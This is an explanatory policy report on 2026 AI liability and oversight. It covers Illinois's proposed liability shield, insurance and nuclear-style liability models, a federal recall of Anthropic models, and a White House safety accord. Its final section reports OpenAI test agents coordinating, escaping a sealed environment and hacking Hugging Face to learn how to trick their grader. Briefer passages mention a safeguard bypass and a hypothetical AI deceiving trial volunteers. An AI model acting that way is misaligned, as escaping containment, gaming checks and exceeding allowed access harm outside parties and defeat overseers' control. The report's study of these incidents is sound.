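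This definition excludes many harms. The bill would not have protected a developer if human hackers directed its model to shut down a power grid, and the chatbot suicide cases would have continued. Illinois law also would not have governed every disaster, because courts often apply the law of the state where the injury happened. Families in Ohio could probably still have sued over deaths there.

Where the shield applied, it would have ended negligence claims. Victims would have had to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it, which is much harder. The cutoff at 100 victims is also odd, because a careless developer whose model helped kill 99 people and did no other damage could have been sued for negligence, while one whose model helped kill 100 could not.

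To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a report summarizing its test results. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, cybersecurity and the point at which the company would consider a model dangerous. It had to state whether the company used outside testers, but the company did not have to use any. Companies could redact trade secrets. The bill set no minimum safety standard and did not require any agency to review the documents. Read literally, it required the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that neglected monitoring after launch might have kept its protection.

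A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the European code in 2025, so each could probably have qualified for the shield without changing its practices. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

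### The rival bill

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Grayslake, had filed SB 3261 a day earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required developers with at least $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it. The plan had to be adequate to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if followed, and the company could not use or release a model that posed such a risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year and pointed out any part of the plan too vague to check. That last duty addresses a weakness of California's law, under which a company can avoid fines by promising little.

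SB 3261 also covered chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and belonged to companies with $25 million or more in revenue. It required those companies to have a plan for preventing self-harm and severe emotional distress among minors, which SB 3444 did not address. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer and up to $50,000 from a chatbot company.

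SB 3261 lets the attorney general collect penalties for breaches of the act, but it gives families no new right to sue. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, overstated the bill by reporting that it would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death or severe distress. Populists who want more lawsuits would have gained nothing from SB 3261, and SB 3444 would have removed some existing claims.

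### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Senators heard testimony on both bills on April 9. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology executives' group, warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might leave the state. That objection applies far more to SB 3261 than to SB 3444, which imposed almost no requirements on developers that did not want the shield. In contrast to SB 3444, another bill at the hearing, from Sue Rezin, a Republican who also co-sponsored SB 3261, would make companies pay when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information caused physical or financial harm.

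OpenAI said SB 3444 reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The leading developers already published safety plans, so giving them immunity in return for disclosure would have produced little new information. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstates it, because developers could still have been sued for smaller harms and reckless conduct. Anthropic would have received the same protection as OpenAI, so it opposed the bill against its narrow legal interest. But it gave up little by opposing a bill that experts thought unlikely to pass, and in 2024 it had asked California to drop penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm.

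Legal scholars were mostly scathing. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. The rule she described, strict liability, applies to activities like blasting, and courts have not yet decided whether it covers building frontier AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the exchange "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very weak promises. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Weil is a fellow at Bullock's institute, according to Harvard College (2026), so their verdicts are not wholly independent.

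In May, OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony obtained by Transformer for *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the shield as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because the safety documents in SB 3444 were conditions for getting the shield, so without it the bill would have required almost nothing.

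OpenAI had also asked for a different safe harbor in 2025. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post by nomadsvagabonds, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom that August, proposing that California exempt companies from its rules if they complied with federal or international frameworks. The letter concerned regulation, while SB 3444 covered victims' lawsuits, but both relied on the same outside frameworks.

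The Illinois Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the deadline for committee action (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 was still pending in the Senate a week earlier (FastDemocracy, *SB 3261*, 2026), but its main ideas survived in SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois enacted in July with both companies' support. Victims of a disaster in Illinois therefore keep their existing claims, as the Legal Examiner notes.

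### What a precaution is worth to the company

Economists judge liability rules partly by whether they lead companies to buy precautions that are worth their cost to society. Suppose a developer can spend $400 million a year on better security around a model, which would cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. Expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million. After subtracting the cost of the security, society would gain $100 million a year.

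Suppose a company with $100 billion to lose causes a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. A court could take all $100 billion, and the victims would still be $900 billion short. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay the full judgment against it. When the company weighs the risk of a disaster, it counts only the $100 billion it could lose rather than the full $1 trillion in harm.

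Under strict liability, the company pays whenever the disaster happens. It expects to lose 0.1 percent of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution saves the company $50 million, far less than the $400 million it costs, so the company does not buy it.

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. A court should call this precaution reasonable, since it costs less than it saves. Buying it would therefore remove the company's whole expected loss of $100 million, whereas under strict liability it would remove only half, so negligence gives the stronger incentive here. The gain could be less than $100 million, because victims might fail to prove carelessness. It would also fall to $50 million if the company had to pay only for the disasters that the precaution would have prevented,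 which are half of the total.

Under the SB 3444 shield, a company that has published the required documents and avoided recklessness owes no damages for a catastrophe whether or not it buys a given precaution, so the purchase does not reduce its liability.

| Rule | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | Expected yearly payment with it | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company able to pay in full, strict liability | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
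| Strict liability, $100 billion to lose | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Negligence, $100 billion to lose | $100 million | $0 | At most $100 million |
| SB 3444 shield | $0 | $0 | $0 |

All the figures are invented, and nobody knows the true odds. The example assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about its average profit, carries no insurance, and would lose no customers after a disaster except through the lawsuits. It also assumes that victims can trace the harm to the company's model and that the disaster falls within the shield's definition. A company might also buy the precaution because its staff do not want to hurt anyone.

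The company's size matters most. Under strict liability, the $400 million precaution is worth buying only if half of 0.1 percent of the company's wealth is at least that much, which requires wealth of $800 billion. Under negligence, $400 billion is enough. In May 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, so a giant developer might buy the precaution even under strict liability. But investors would probably cut the company's valuation sharply after a disaster, whatever the courts did, leaving less for a lawsuit to take. A disaster ten times as large would also cost the company no more. As Weil argued in Noema, a firm certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

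A company that knows a precaution would halve the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster and refuses to pay for it might well be reckless, in which case SB 3444 would not have protected it. Assuming that the shield would cover such a company therefore favors the bill's critics. The shield would most reliably have protected a developer that had never studied the danger closely enough to know what the precaution would achieve.

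### Regulation, near misses and compulsory insurance

A regulator could require the $400 million precaution. That would work even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster, which is why many safety advocates want regulation as well as liability. But the regulator has to get the numbers right. If the precaution really cost $600 million, the rule would waste $100 million a year. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that rules are good at enforcing known safety practices but give little incentive to look for new ones. He would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps.

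To deal with judgment-proof companies, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, when the company can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers, deceives and pressures people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

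In the precaution example, near misses have to be fairly common for this to work. Suppose skipping the precaution creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a small accident that exposes the danger, and buying the precaution removes that chance. Damages of $10 billion would then give the company an expected cost of $500 million a year, enough to make it buy the precaution. If the chance were only 0.1 percent, the damages would need to be $500 billion, which is more than the company has.

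Current law would not allow the punitive award in Weil's example. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, a rule Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change. The award is also 200 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times would be constitutional. Weil concedes that juries would struggle to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened, but replies that regulators must make the same estimate with less information, before any system has failed. He also admits that liability works badly if small accidents do not precede large ones, or if hostile governments steal a model from a company that could not have stopped them.

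Weil also wants legislators to require liability insurance, with the amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money. In the example, an insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the company would save more than the precaution's $400 million cost. But no insurer could write that policy, because all American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in capital. With a more plausible $100 billion of cover added to the company's own $100 billion, the precaution would save only $100 million a year.

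However, insurers can do more than charge premiums. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm even though insured companies have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can limit moral hazard by inspecting clients, demanding safety measures, refusing cover or paying for safety research. They have also failed to limit it, by underpricing risk to win customers or encouraging clients to comply only on paper.

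Trout first looks for forces that already push companies to take too little care, and finds several in frontier AI, including limited assets, a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that one company pays for and its rivals copy. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because customers punish a company for products that hurt them but may not notice a risk to strangers. Whether insurers do help depends on the type of risk, client and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

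Trout recommends one specialist insurer for frontier AI, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Sharing costs would help with research in particular. If the $400 million precaution were a discovery that five developers could all use, each would pay $80 million. He would ban "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns to cover itself, because they bring in no outside judgment. He does not expect the shared insurer to appear without a legal mandate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in compulsory cover, though he says it did not fund the research. His evidence is economic theory and past cases from other industries. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity insurance the same year.

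### The nuclear model

Trout has also argued for strict, exclusive and limited liability, modeled on American nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear companies owe after an accident. Each reactor operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more money. After a serious accident, the operator cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, and the same fund pays for its suppliers' mistakes, so victims do not have to work out who was at fault.

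In the example, a $16 billion cap would weaken the developer's incentive, because the precaution would save it 0.05 percent of that amount, or $8 million a year. Nuclear law allows this because a separate regulator licenses and inspects reactors, and because a cap makes the risk small enough for insurers to take on. Victims also get money sooner and with less argument. No accident has severely tested the cap. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million.

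Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can write rules that work, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI system. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest AI disasters. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. This slightly overstates the case, because even a capped policy gives an insurer a reason to inspect, but a $16 billion cap would cover only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss. SB 3444 lacked the nuclear law's compulsory insurance and licensing.

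### The best case for a shield

The first argument for some kind of shield is that the law is uncertain, as the chatbot cases show. A company that cannot estimate its liability may delay useful releases or stop publishing model parameters, and a new competitor may be unable to raise money. A shield statute with clear conditions would remove much of that uncertainty, but a statute with a clear duty of care would also do so without taking away victims' claims.

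Liability can also deter too much when a company captures only a small part of the value it creates. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the world, earns its developer $1 billion and carries $2 billion of expected harm. If the developer must pay for all of the harm, it will not release the model, and the world loses $8 billion in expected net benefit. Weil replies that the government should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, because letting a company escape the cost of its risks is a badly targeted subsidy. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the concern about over-deterrence more weight. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends negligence as the main rule partly because it takes account of benefits to others. Under negligence, the developer could release the model if it took reasonable care, and would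 still have a reason to take cheap precautions.

SB 3444 does not address over-deterrence well. Over-deterrence is most likely for harms that a company can pay for, because strict liability makes it bear their full cost, and the bill still allowed suits over those harms. It removed liability for the largest disasters, where companies' limited wealth already made the threat of liability too weak. The shield has some justification, since managers who dread bankruptcy might be more cautious than average losses imply.

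*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance, like people already buy for car accidents and medical bills, compensates people for unexpected AI losses more efficiently than making companies pay even when they are not at fault. That may be right for ordinary accidents, but a disaster that killed thousands could overwhelm the victims' insurers as easily as the developer's. A victim's policy also gives the developer no reason to be careful.

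A stronger argument for some protection is that, as Ramakrishnan warns, the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that commissions a study and learns that a precaution would halve the danger has created evidence against itself. Because society depends heavily on these companies to discover the risks, he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". Aviation offers a partial remedy, since pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A shield for AI developers could likewise reward companies for disclosing risks, but SB 3444 required only redacted summaries, and its exception for recklessness gave companies another reason to avoid investigating closely. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral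 experts checking that developers investigate their risks properly.

Vaccine law is an example of a more balanced way to limit liability. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market, Congress restricted suits against the rest. There was a good case for this relief because vaccines also protect people who never pay for them. In return, a tax on each dose finances a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Vaccines also need federal approval before they can be sold. SB 3444 had neither a compensation fund nor an approval requirement.

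Other proposed liability shields for AI cover less than the Illinois bill or require more of developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals make mistakes while using AI. A developer would have to publish the model's design specifications and known limits, and would lose protection if it acted recklessly. A patient could still sue the doctor, whereas victims of a catastrophe under SB 3444 might have been able to sue only the terrorist who caused it. Congress has not passed the act.

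In April 2025, before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball proposed that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This is a better trade than SB 3444 offered because it includes outside inspection, but certifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient, and the government would have to be willing to shut down lenient certifiers.

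## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and federal control without a statute

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market for nearly three weeks. No AI statute gave the department that power. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The Trump administration had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating the same companies. The White House has since added a confidential testing framework and a voluntary accord, so federal control over frontier developers has grown without a vote in Congress.

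### The evidence behind the alarm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. Outside checks of the model's hacking ability are better evidence than the company's own announcement.

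Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other developers stayed on that trend, they would have matched Mythos by about November, so holding it back gave defenders roughly half a year to prepare.

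The UK government's AI Security Institute ran more direct tests, in which models attacked simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Frazier notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also alarmed the institute, and that OpenAI too withheld general access at first.

By December the institute had published much stronger results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. The testers had hardened that network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

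The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. The results therefore show what such a model could do for someone who stole it or defeated its safeguards. They provide little evidence about what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, which was the subject of the June dispute.

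### The June 2 order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. The review in Trump's own order of June 2, 2026 is optional, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates the reversal when it describes the new order as the end of a full circle.

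Accelerationists had already softened the plan. Trump postponed signing an earlier version, due on May 21, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. The signed order allows 30, and *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that some industry officials had wanted 14.

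Under the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by comparing its hacking ability with a classified threshold. A developer may ask for that decision, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model before everyone else. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, though many news reports said they come before the public launch. Because the threshold concerns only cyberattacks, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

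Developers get little protection in return. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the government has no deadline for responding, and that a developer can hardly contest a designation when the record is classified. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" only for the section on pre-release review, and another clause preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

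### Two models off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law treats sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

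Export control was a poor fit for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital trying to secure its network would have lost access.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. Anthropic also says that researchers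 at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for a recall looks weak.

Officials allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, with access returning the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that technology reaches people who should not have it.

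By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

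OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a government request, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported. With the June 12 letter as a precedent, a company has good reason to treat such a request as more than advice.

### Is this licensing without rules?

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June 12 decision a "de facto licensing regime" that gave the affected company no due process. He objects that officials had to improvise with legal powers not designed for frontier AI, but he takes no position on whether the recall was wise.

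Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, spoke for the administration at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that CAISI is responsible for them. He also said that private letters telling a company it needs an export license do not require the review by other departments that license applications receive.

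Kessler is probably right about the procedure. The department used the same kind of letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the lawsuits companies normally use to challenge agencies. But when Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. With that answer he conceded most of Bullock's charge, because a framework is hardly voluntary if a company that ignores it may lose its foreign customers. Anthropic also could not have followed the framework in June, because Trump's order gave officials until August 1 to design it.

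The administration's strongest defense is the need for speed. If officials learn on a Friday that a public model can help attackers, they cannot spend a year writing a rule, and a published threshold might help hostile governments judge what American agencies fear most. That justifies an emergency power, and perhaps some secrecy about test methods, but not withholding the reasons for using the power once the emergency is over.

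Officials have kept the framework private too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they met the leading developers at the White House in early August and that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy. Small laboratories cannot easily plan releases around rules they cannot see. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

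### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to "four layers" of checks on frontier models:

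- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), and ensure that it does not hack other systems
- an internal team that verifies those controls and sees that problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord's wording is soft. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" take these steps. The text is slightly stronger than that. In the long excerpts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories write near the end that their companies are "committed to doing this",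 and they also write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by then, according to the White House statement quoted in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

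The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method. The accord also does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Illinois law requires companies to publish them in redacted form.

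Under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The FTC can still sue a company that deceives customers about its safety practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The Commerce Department could also send another letter like the one of June 12. Both depend on the administration's willingness to act, which outsiders cannot predict. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force has already intervened once, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

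Whether the accord changes anything probably depends on the company. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that every signatory already had all four layers. But Bullock describes xAI's published safety framework as "barebones", so a serious outside audit could require more of xAI than of Anthropic.

### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties on testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover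 could be fined €300 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a single violation.

The EU's AI Act is lighter than a licensing system in that it does not require approval before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. The Commission can order a withdrawal if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before fining a company, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's highest court can review the amount of the fine.

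| Instrument | What triggers it | What officials can do | Public criteria | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Test the model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No | None |
| June 12 export-control letter | The Commerce Department's judgment of the risk | Require a license for every foreign user | No | Fines and prison under export law |
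| September 29 accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Nothing directly | No common standard | None |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Demand documents, evaluate, order withdrawal | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

These European procedures would have given Anthropic reasons and a chance to respond, but would probably have taken longer than one Friday afternoon. The Commission has also barely used its powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped AI agents.

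### How the camps judged it

Accelerationists split over whether a government they support should hold this power. Sacks worked to shrink the June order, but ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick and Kessler used a much blunter power. At the July hearing Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

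Frazier's objection to vetting by presidential command rests on the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and on Justice Robert Jackson's view that a president who defies Congress has the least power. The precedent is a strong objection to a general vetting system created by decree, but a weaker one to the June 12 letter, because Congress did pass an export-control statute. A court would first have to decide whether that statute covers a chatbot's answers.

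The accord suits accelerationists who trust companies to police themselves, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without an order, and OpenAI announced in the week of the signing that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports. Others respond to the suggestion that the steps might become law with the camp's usual argument that regulation protects incumbents. Ferguson has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors, according to AI Central.

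Safety advocates mostly want the government to keep the power to block a release, but under a statute with published criteria. Anthropic, which had to withdraw its models under the informal system, wrote on June 12 that any such process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As in Massachusetts, the company has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals. Bullock's case is better because he has no product to sell and accepts that the recall may have been justified. Bills before Congress would create parts of such a system, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking one of them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

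The accord satisfied few people in this camp. The safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish wrote that "Self-regulation isn't working." Two weeks before the signing, Amodei had called for slower development, mandatory audits and permanent outside evaluators inside the companies. The accord included only the audits, and made them voluntary. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

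Populists distrust the private dealing itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of large corporations, called the accord "a recipe for disaster". Marcus, who belongs to no camp, summed up the populist complaint by paraphrasing the accord as an agreement "not to give the public a voice". The signatories are to meet regularly and set standards for themselves, which comes close to the capture that Hawley warned of in 2023. At the July hearing Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing Democrat from Washington State, pressed Kessler on the report about Jassy's call. Even if Kessler's denial is true, Amazon's research prompted a recall within days of the models' release. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a child's death, by contrast, have had to go to court.

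## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and who should pay

In July 2026, less than two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organizations during tests. Nobody was injured, and nobody at the companies appears to have intended the attacks. They are a hard case for American law because it mainly punishes intentional hacking.

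### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It switched off the safeguards it puts on its public models and ran the agents in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran their own code there, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

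OpenAI then let in three outside investigators for six days. Two were from METR, the nonprofit that Sacks later attacked, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

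Many of these agents had an exercise that turned out to be impossible. Within hours the group worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check how they had done it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built a check on how answers were produced.

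METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove private information from their report. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages come from logs, so they are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigation's biggest omission is OpenAI's own response, so almost all public information about what the company knew beforehand comes from OpenAI.

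OpenAI's record is still damaging, because its staff saw warning signs for weeks before the agents escaped. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking exercises, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took that service offline, tightened its settings and restarted the exercises on July 7. On July 8 the agents escaped through a different flaw.

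Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to discover the company's own role, and it publicly took responsibility on July 21. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

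### The other disclosures

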